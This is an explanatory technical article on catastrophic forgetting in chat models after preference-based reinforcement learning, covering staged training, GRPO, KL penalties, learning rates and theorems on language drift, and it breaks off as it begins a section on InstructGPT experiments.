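# Catastrophic Forgetting After Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning, and the Staged Training Schedules Meant to Prevent It

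## How chat models are trained in stages, and what it means for one to forget

In 2026, IBM put its Granite 4.1 language models through a stage of training meant to make them better at chat. The stage raised their chat scores but lowered their scores in school arithmetic, according to *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, IBM's account of how it built the models.

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of an earlier ability because of later training on something else. Chat models are at risk because developers train them in stages. Each stage has its own data and measure of success, but all of them adjust the same weights, the billions of numbers the model uses to turn a prompt into an answer. A stage that rewards good conversation has no way to detect a loss in arithmetic unless the developer adds one.

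### From predicting text to answering people

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of documents. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. IBM pre-trained Granite 4.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Web pages made up about 59% of the first 10 trillion and mathematics 7%. For the next 2 trillion, IBM raised the share of mathematics to about 35%. After pre-training alone, the version with 8 billion weights could do a good deal of arithmetic, scoring 73.5% on GSM8K, a test of school math word problems.

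The result is a base model, which continues text instead of answering questions. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

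Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of that. The model still trains on next-token prediction, but the data are now prompts paired with good answers that people or other models wrote in advance, and the model learns to reproduce those answers. IBM used about 4.1 million such examples. Lambert describes this stage as mostly teaching format and the basics of following instructions. The examples give the model answers to copy, but no information about which of two passable answers people would rather read.

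That information comes from comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, that assigns each answer a single number. The link between the numbers and the picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1950s statistics for ranking contestants by their results against each other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

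Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, which raises the probability that the formula gives to the choices people made. Two answers with equal rewards should each win half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer should win 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88%. Chess ratings follow the same curve on a different scale. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used their reward-model loss to fit such ratings to chat models. A lead of 100 points on that scale corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

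This formula uses only the differences between rewards, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. The formula also has no term for correctness. If raters tend to prefer a friendly, well-organised answer with an arithmetic error to a curt correct one, a well-fitted reward model will score the friendly answer higher too.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the chat model against the reward model. The training data are prompts without answers. IBM used about 17,920, all general chat. The chat model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests, and usually returns 1 or 0. The score no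 longer depends on raters' taste, but RLVR only works on tasks where someone can write such a program.

Developers order these steps differently. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, used SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes how DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, alternates SFT and reinforcement learning, and how several developers in 2026 train a specialist model for each domain, then use the specialists to teach a single model. Lambert also estimates that, on balance, reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pre-training. More and longer stages create more opportunities for one stage to undo the effects of another.

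### One update, with numbers

In reinforcement learning, a policy maps situations to probabilities of actions. Here the policy is the chat model, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current version of the model, and off-policy when they come from a person, another model or a much older version. SFT is off-policy in this sense.

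A whole family of algorithms comes down to one line, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, puts at the centre of the subject. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make answer $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how much better or worse the answer did than average. The update makes the answer more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative.

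"Better than average" needs an average, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model, gets one cheaply. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version of RLVR in which the reward $R_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prompt is a question about the cost of 12 pens at three for £2, and the model writes four answers, only one of which reaches the correct total of £8. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. The update pushes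 up the probability of every token in the correct answer and pushes down the probability of every token in the wrong answers, a third as strongly for each.

The update applies equally to every token in a correct answer, including an opening greeting or the bullet points used to set out the working. Over many prompts, the effects on incidental features average out, but the model keeps learning any stylistic habit that correlates with high reward.

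RLHF uses the same arithmetic, with reward-model scores in place of the ones and zeros. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) notes this limitation for tasks that are too easy or too hard.

In full, GRPO first works out a term for each answer:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ c_{i,t}A_i\big)$$

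where $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token number $t$ under the current weights, divided by the probability under the weights that generated it. The clipped ratio $c_{i,t}$ is the same number, held between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. GRPO then maximises the average over prompts of

$$\operatorname{mean}(S_1,\dots,S_G)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

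The clipping keeps one batch of answers from moving any token's probability very far: once the ratio has changed by more than $\epsilon$ in the rewarded direction, moving it further earns nothing. The last term is the KL penalty, a cost for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before the stage.

This formula allows forgetting because it covers only the prompts that the developer chose for the stage. In an RLHF stage made of general chat, no answer to a mathematics problem receives a score, so the reward does nothing to preserve the probabilities of good mathematical answers. Training on chat can still change them, because the model uses the same weights for chat and mathematics.

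### Where the two terms come from

The problem with shared weights is older than language models. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, also using school arithmetic. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts how they trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit or a digit to one, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 corresponding sums with two. Within five rounds of the new sums, accuracy on the old ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero by round 15. People also lose old associations when they learn new ones, but they do so gradually, which is why the network's forgetting is called "catastrophic".

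McCloskey and Cohen also trained a network on two lists of paired items. It learned both without difficulty when they mixed the lists, but forgot the first almost completely when they taught one list after the other. Developers now choose between the same two approaches on a far larger scale when they decide whether to train a model on all domains together in a joint stage or on one domain at a time in a sequential schedule.

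French traces catastrophic forgetting to a network's single set of shared weights. Sharing weights also lets the network generalise from one case to another, so designers can't simply eliminate the problem. The word "catastrophic" overstates most of what happens to chat models, which tend to lose some points on a benchmark rather than an entire skill such as addition.

The newer term "alignment tax" comes from a different worry, that an AI system which reliably does what people want may be less capable than one without that constraint. Askell and colleagues brought the term into the research literature in 2021, but Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

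Askell and colleagues measured the "alignment tax" of a mild intervention, a prompt of 14 example conversations placed before each question. With the prompt, small models wrote worse code, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. Askell and colleagues did not measure the effect of RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper applied the term to RLHF in March 2022, and it now usually means the capability that a model loses when it is trained towards human preferences.

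### The tests

Most of the evidence on forgetting in chat models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Nine of them appear repeatedly in developers' records.

| Benchmark | Content | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic | Final number |
| DeepMind-Math | School mathematics, from arithmetic to calculus, that a program generates from templates | Final answer |
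| AIME | An American competition for strong high-school students, 15 problems to a paper | Final answer, a whole number from 0 to 999 |
| IFEval | Requests with checkable conditions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas | A program checks each condition |
| IFBench | The same idea with newer and less familiar conditions | A program checks each condition |
| ArenaHard | Several hundred difficult requests from real users | A judge model compares the answer with a baseline model's |
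| AlpacaEval | 805 everyday requests | A judge model compares the answer with a reference model's |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems with release dates, so that testers can choose ones newer than the training data | The code must pass hidden tests |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in 14 subject areas, with up to ten options each | Chosen option |

A model scores ArenaHard and AlpacaEval by estimating which answer people would prefer. This is close to what a reward model does, so we would expect a stage of RLHF to raise those scores. The other seven benchmarks have answers that a program can check.

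### What a falling score can mean

The usual definition of forgetting is a subtraction. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, take $K$ benchmarks that lie outside the subject of the training, average the model's scores $c_k$ on them, and subtract the average after training from the average before:

$$F = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi_{\text{before}}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi_{\text{after}})$$

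A positive $F$ means the model got worse. They apply this measure to a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model, but it works for any training stage.

Because $F$ is an average, gains on one benchmark can hide a fall on another (a regression). A stage that adds three points in coding and takes three from mathematics has an $F$ of zero. "Before" is also ambiguous in a long pipeline, because it can mean the checkpoint that entered the stage or the SFT model from several stages earlier. A model can drop well below that checkpoint while staying ahead of the SFT model.

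$F$ also does not distinguish between causes. In the worst case, the weights behind an ability have changed so much that neither prompting nor brief retraining restores it. French describes a test for this, dating back to nineteenth-century experiments on human memory, in which the network is retrained on the old material and the time it takes to relearn it is measured. Some networks that had apparently forgotten everything relearned it very quickly, so much of it must have survived, but other networks did not relearn it quickly.

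Language models can quickly relearn a task they seem to have forgotten. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose performance on an old task collapsed within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers tried to recover the old task from checkpoints saved during the new training. They could restore performance to nearly 100% from checkpoints in the first 150 steps, and to 96% from the end of training.

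Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model can regain some forgotten facts without retraining on them. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on new biographies, whose facts overlapped with B but not with A. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then declined slowly and permanently.

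The researchers attribute the collapse to early updates that moved the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. This shift hid the facts in A but barely changed how their representations were arranged relative to each other, and the collapse disappeared when the researchers subtracted the shift. The slow decline came from small changes specific to each fact, which accumulated. The experiment used fine-tuning on facts, without reinforcement learning, so the mechanism may not apply to preference training. But in preference training too, a single accuracy measurement is not enough to tell whether an ability is hidden or erased.

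A chat model may also fail to show a skill it still has for more mundane reasons. After preference training, it may write answers so long that they reach the length limit, or put the result in a friendly sentence when the grading program expects only a number. Askell and colleagues found that formatting changes affected scores on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, much more than the prompt whose harm to performance they were trying to measure. Users may not care whether a skill is hidden or erased, but developers should, because a short repair stage might easily restore a hidden skill but would have to teach an erased one again.

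A drop in score may also be due to chance. A score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, and a model that samples its answers will not get the same ones right every time. With true accuracy $p$ and $n$ questions, the standard error is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so at 90% accuracy the standard error is 0.8 points, and a one-point drop is weak evidence of a real change. A year's AIME has only 30 problems across two papers, so each problem is worth 3.3 points, and at 50% accuracy the standard error is about 9 points. Testers often average many runs of AIME, which reduces the variation from sampling answers but not the error from using so few problems.

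Comparing the two models question by question measures the difference between them more precisely than subtracting their totals, because both faced the same questions. It still does not account for chance variation in training. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds end at somewhat different scores, and a second run of a large model costs as much as the first. Some of the values of $F$ that Kim and colleagues report are below half a point.

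## Theory of how the KL penalty and the learning rate limit drift

The two main ways to keep a reinforcement learning stage from changing a model too much are to add a KL penalty to the objective and to take smaller and fewer steps. The penalty changes which policy the training moves towards, while the size and number of steps determine how far it moves. Neither method directly protects abilities that the stage's prompts do not use.

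In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty, an idea they took from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, when they trained GPT-2 against a reward model. They wanted it to keep the answers varied, keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores were valid, and, in the writing-style tasks, keep the text coherent and on topic.

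### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt $x$, the objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, then averages over the answers the current policy gives. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

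If the policy could take any shape at all, calculus would give the best one exactly. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which enforces the rule that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Only the reward and the log ratio differ between answers, so the log ratio must equal $r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the optimum:

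$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well. In the notation used here, the proof rewrites the objective as

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to moving the policy toward $\pi^*$, a reweighted copy of the reference. An answer that has zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under $\pi^*$, however high its reward.

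$Z(x)$ cancels when two answers are compared, so the odds of one against the other are the reference odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a chatty answer with probability 0.2 and a terse one with probability 0.8, and the reward model scores the chatty answer 0.2 higher. With β = 0.05, the odds of the chatty answer rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, from 0.25 to 13.6. Its probability becomes about 0.93, and the KL divergence is about 1.27 nats. With β = 0.09, the factor is only about 9, the probability is about 0.70, and the divergence is about 0.58 nats, less than half its value at β = 0.05.

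The optimal probability of the chatty answer is 0.93 because raising it further would increase the penalty more than the expected reward. If the terse answer's reward is zero, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.186 and a penalty of 0.063, for a net value of 0.123. A policy that always gave the chatty answer would have an expected reward of 0.2, but its KL divergence of 1.61 nats would add a penalty of 0.080, for a net value of 0.120.

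### Why the same β can mean different things

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so it optimises a slightly different objective and the formula above is an idealisation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that the policies GRPO settles at do not have the exponential form of $\pi^*$, and that the effective weight of the penalty changes with the spread of the rewards.

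In the chatty–terse example, the rewards under the reference policy have a standard deviation of 0.08. Dividing the rewards by 0.08 multiplies every reward difference by 12.5, so a β of 0.05 acts like a β of 0.004 on the original scale. Once the model is chatty 93% of the time, the standard deviation has fallen to 0.05, and the same β acts like 0.0025. The penalty therefore weakens as the policy becomes more uniform, when a developer worried about drift might want it to get stronger.

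GRPO's normalisation also removes the effect of the reward model's scale. If every score were ten times larger, the standard deviation would be too, so the normalised rewards would stay the same. In a pipeline that uses raw scores, the same change would be equivalent to dividing β by ten. Two developers who both report a β of 0.05 may therefore be using penalties of very different strength. The KL that a run reached is easier to compare, provided both reports measure it in the same way and on similar prompts.

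### Drift on prompts outside the stage

In the RLHF loop that Lambert describes, the KL penalty compares the probabilities that the policy and the frozen reference model assign to each answer the policy gives to a training prompt. The penalty, like the reward, is therefore computed only on the current stage's prompts.

The central weakness of the KL penalty as a defence against forgetting is that it measures drift only on the training prompts. Suppose those are all chat prompts, and two settings of the weights produce identical answers to every one, but with one setting the model can no longer do arithmetic. The objective has the same value for both settings because it includes no arithmetic prompts.

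In the example, the damage might happen if one weight both controls how chatty the model is and makes it more likely to skip its working on arithmetic problems. Suppose that changing this weight shifts the log-odds of skipping by half as much as it shifts the log-odds of a chatty answer, and that the reference model skips its working 5% of the time. At the optimum for β = 0.05, the log-odds of a chatty answer have risen by 4, so the log-odds of skipping have risen by 2, and the model now skips its working 28% of the time. The penalty does not include this increase in skipping.

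With β = 0.09, the figure would be 14%. A stronger penalty helps on other prompts only indirectly, by limiting the changes in chat behaviour that also alter the arithmetic. KL on the stage's own prompts is still a useful warning, since *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that it predicts how much a model forgets.

Drift can also build up where the penalty does not measure it. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 8,500 mathematics problems using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.01. They tracked the KL on the models' answers and how far the probability the models assigned to the problem text moved from its starting value. The KL on answers stayed almost flat while the drift on the problem text kept rising. The text came from the training problems, so the experiment does not measure forgetting of another subject,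 but it shows that the KL on answers can stay low while the model's other predictions keep changing.

*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that developers compute KL terms on the current task, so the terms do not guarantee that broader knowledge survives. It proposes replay as a remedy. Developers can also keep the penalty but compute it on prompts from the subject they want to protect, though they must then know in advance what the model might lose.

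### What the learning rate and number of steps do

The penalty has no effect on the direction of the very first update. In the two-answer example, let $p$ be the probability of the chatty answer and $z$ its log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, with $z_{\text{ref}}$ the value under the reference. The gradient of the objective with respect to $z$ is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\big[\Delta r - \beta (z - z_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

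At the start of training, $z = z_{\text{ref}}$, so the penalty term is zero and β has no effect on the update. The penalty term grows as $z$ moves away from $z_{\text{ref}}$, and it cancels the reward term when the log-odds have risen by $\Delta r/\beta$. Until the policy gets near that point, the learning rate and number of steps largely determine how far it has moved.

With β = 0 there is no such point, and the chatty answer's probability keeps climbing towards 1 until the run ends. For a model whose only weight is $z$, exact gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 reaches a probability of 0.70 after about 50 steps and 0.93 after about 125. Halving the learning rate doubles both step counts. A developer could therefore get either policy in the worked example without a penalty, by choosing when to end the run. With a penalty, the run would settle at that policy even if training continued.

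Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments, they instead set a target KL and adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per update, raising it when the measured KL was above the target and lowering it when the measured KL was below.

One advantage of small steps over the penalty is that they limit how far the weights move, so the limit applies to every prompt the model might receive. With Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 250 steps can therefore move a weight by at most about 0.00025, whether it matters for chat, arithmetic or both.

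A small learning rate slows useful learning along with harmful side effects, and the same amount of weight movement can be harmless or damaging depending on its direction. A developer can tune β by watching KL on the stage's prompts, but has to test arithmetic separately to find out whether the learning rate was low enough.

### The two directions of KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalty in the objective above is the reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over answers from the current policy, while the forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over answers from the reference. When the chatty answer has reached a probability of 0.93, the reverse KL is 1.27 nats and the forward KL is 1.66.

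The gap widens if training removes the terse answer altogether. The reverse KL levels off at 1.61 nats because it averages over the policy's own answers, which no longer include the terse one. The forward KL goes to infinity because the reference still gives the terse answer 80% of the time. A forward KL term therefore penalizes the loss of old behaviour much more heavily.

Minimising forward KL protects old behaviour only if the distribution the answers are sampled from includes that behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a model that mixes an old behaviour, with share $w$, and a new one, with share $1-w$. SFT on new data alone minimises the forward KL from the new data to the model. If the two behaviours never overlap and the model already has the new one right, this KL equals $\log\frac{1}{1-w}$,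 which is 0.69 when half the model's output is old behaviour and zero when none is. Training therefore drives $w$ to zero, even if the model had learned the old behaviour perfectly.

Reinforcement learning does better in their analysis because it minimises the reverse KL to a target that contains both behaviours, and the minimum lies where $w$ equals the old behaviour's share of the target. But a stage with only chat prompts has no target for arithmetic answers, so the result gives little reason to expect the model to retain arithmetic.

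*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares forward and reverse KL penalties in training. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, using a reward model for the chat stage. They also tested their own penalty, CoKL, which applies forward KL only to correct answers, using a separate set of prompts. A model scores 100 if it kept the mathematics scores it had before the chat stage, and 0 if it did no better than a model trained on chat without a penalty.

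| Model | Reverse KL | Forward KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68 | 71 | 72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26 | 73 | 75 |
| Qwen3-4B | −340 | 45 | 46 |

Forward KL retained far more than reverse KL in the two larger models, and restricting forward KL to correct answers added only a point or two. The −340 means that the average loss in mathematics was over four times as large with the reverse penalty as with no penalty. That looks more like a failed run than a general property of reverse KL. Even with the best penalty, the largest model still had more than half the loss it had without one.

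### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

No developer can sum over every possible answer, so training code estimates the KL from the answers it has sampled. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the estimate from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a token-level version in which each token carries its own share of the penalty and the reward model's score is added at the end of the answer. GRPO instead adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiates it directly. It usually uses the K3 estimate, $u - 1 - \log u$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. The simpler K1 estimate is $-\log u$.

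K1 and K3 both average to the true KL divergence. In the worked example at 0.93, K1 is 1.54 for a chatty answer and −2.46 for a terse one, while K3 is 0.75 for the chatty answer and 8.26 for the terse one. Both average 1.27 over the policy's answers. But training follows gradients, and two estimates with the same average can have different gradients.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradients for on-policy training. Putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient of the reverse KL, but putting it in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, which adds noise without restraining drift. K3 in the loss, as in GRPO, pushes in the direction of a forward KL on each token. A developer who reports a reverse KL but uses standard GRPO code is therefore training with something closer to a forward KL.

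The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, and K1 in the loss made many runs unstable. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both trained stably, and K1 in the reward scored higher. For Qwen with β = 0.05, its relative advantage averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training subject. For Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Correct gradients helped both models, but the results do not show consistently whether the new skill or the old ones benefit more.

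### Resetting the reference

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes how the KL term can come to dominate the loss in long runs with a fixed reference, until the policy barely changes. To fix this, the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser.

Each reset allows another full round of drift. If every round reached its optimum, two rounds would multiply the original odds by $e^{2\Delta r/\beta}$, the same as one round with half the β. In the worked example with β = 0.09, the probability of the chatty answer would rise from 0.20 to 0.70 in the first round and to 0.96 in the second.

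*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference policy with a schedule that keeps the original reference and divides β by the round number. The two methods have the same theoretical optimum. The schedule beat a fixed β but did worse than resets. The researchers attribute this gap to resets keeping the policy close to the good region it found in the previous round.

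Resetting the reference model returns the reported KL to zero, even though the trained model is still just as far from its original starting point. A developer who wants to track forgetting should therefore keep measuring KL from the original model as well.

### The case for dropping the penalty, and the reply

Many developers of reasoning models set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. The main argument for this is that RLVR doesn't need the penalty to keep the policy away from answers that the reward scores wrongly. A reward model learns to approximate human preferences and becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, so a policy that drifts far enough may find bad answers with high scores. A program that checks a final number isn't learned from examples, so it doesn't become unreliable in this way as the policy drifts.

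In *Q&A 3*, a set of course slides, Lambert broadly accepts this argument and adds that Tülu 3 models learned mathematics through RLVR without getting worse at other tasks. The slides list Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral and Skywork OR-1 as models trained with β = 0. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, while DeepSeek-R1 was trained with one. NVIDIA had earlier defended the penalty but used none for Nemotron-Cascade.

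The KL penalty can also limit exploration, because a model learning to solve harder problems has to try things the reference model would rarely do. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied a small language model on an arithmetic task and found that a few "critical tokens" strongly affected whether it succeeded. Despite the title, they kept the penalty but modified it to favour exploration on those tokens, which made training more efficient.

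In RLVR, a small KL penalty does little to limit the accuracy of the optimal policy. With rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference is right 20% of the time and β is 0.05, the optimal policy is wrong about once in 120 million attempts. Any harm from the penalty must therefore come mostly from slower or distorted learning during training. This harm can be substantial. Shah and colleagues got lower scores as they raised β from 0.05 to 1, and *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports reduced gains in mathematics at values as low as 0.001.

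The counterargument is that an accurate reward addresses only one reason for having a penalty. *Scaling Up RL* defends the penalty as a way to keep answers varied and training stable. Shah and colleagues found that both of their stable versions of the penalty prevented breakdowns when the answers came from a much older copy of the policy, which is common in large training runs. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a penalty when the only reward came at the end of a task. However, those models started from scratch, so they had no earlier abilities to protect, and the penalty measured drift from the policy that had just generated the answers.

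An accurate reward does not prevent a model from forgetting other subjects, and the usual KL penalty does not directly prevent it either. If models trained with RLVR and no penalty forget little, as in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, the reason must be how on-policy training changes the model.

Even on the subject a stage trains, a KL penalty toward a fixed reference can preserve only what the reference already contained. It counts a solution that the model finds halfway through training as drift. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* tracks problems that a model learns to solve during reinforcement learning and then loses before the run ends. In coding, the starting model could already solve nearly all the problems at least once in 64 tries, and a β of 0.01 preserved most of that coverage but sharply limited further improvement. In mathematics, where the model had more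 left to discover, it lost more with the penalty than with replay of its earlier successes.

### The theorems on language drift

In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved results about a particular kind of forgetting, in which a model stops writing its reasoning in normal human language. They measure this language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

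where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the unknown distribution of the reasoning and answers that people would write. Drift is large when the model gives very little probability to text that people would produce.

The theorems cover text-only models that write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before giving an answer. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Vocabulary and text length are finite. The models, the human distribution and the SFT data all assign every possible text a nonzero probability, and the RLVR data do the same for every pair of prompt and answer. For each prompt, some answers must also be more probable than others in the data. Sullivan and Koller define an RLVR run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and an SFT run as any sequence whose fit to the training data never gets worse. They do not model a learning rate, a KL penalty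 or a specific algorithm.

Their first theorem is that RLVR permits unlimited language drift. The reward depends only on the total probability of the correct answer, summed over every chain of thought that leads to it. A model can therefore shift probability from readable reasoning to gibberish that ends in the same answer without changing its reward. Repeating this shift can make the readable reasoning arbitrarily rare, so the drift has no upper limit.

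According to the second theorem, SFT has a finite limit because the training data include reasoning as well as answers. A model would fit the data worse and worse if it let the probability of any text shrink towards zero. The limit might still be very large, since it depends on how probable unusual texts are in the data.

The third theorem is the most relevant to penalties. It shows that for any cap on language drift, some looser cap permits a higher expected reward. The best policy for reward puts all its probability on the most likely answer, but people give other answers too, and dropping those entirely would make the drift infinite. The theorem does not give the size of the trade-off. Suppose a question has two possible answers and people choose the correct one 60% of the time. A model must drift at least 1.18 nats to be right 99% of the time and 2.09 nats to be right 99.9% of the time.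 Each further tenfold cut in errors requires another 0.92 nats of drift for a smaller gain in reward.

Whether this trade-off continues without end depends on the direction of KL. If the cap were on the reverse KL instead, and the reference were also right 60% of the time, a model could approach perfect accuracy within 0.51 nats, and raising the cap further would gain nothing. The theorem therefore does not imply that the ordinary KL penalty must always limit reward. Nor does it show that better performance requires unreadable reasoning, because the required drift can occur entirely in the answers. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this but argue that changing which answer follows a given chain of thought also changes what the reasoning means.

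Sullivan and Koller did not test the third theorem. To compare RLVR with SFT, they trained three small models on GSM8K, with five random seeds for each method. They then measured how easy the reasoning was to follow by asking other models to guess the final answer from part of it. For Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which could solve almost none of the problems at the start, reasoning from RLVR was harder to follow than reasoning from SFT. There was almost no difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which could already solve many of the problems and improved largely by learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drift is a side effect of learning something new, and that RLVR causes little drift when it mainly brings out existing abilities.

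## Experiments on preference training: what is lost and which remedies help

OpenAI ran into the alignment tax when it built InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which GRPO later simplified. Both algorithms use the same clipping, but PPO uses a second network to estimate how well an average answer would do, while GRPO compares a group of answers. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted writing, ideas or answers to questions.

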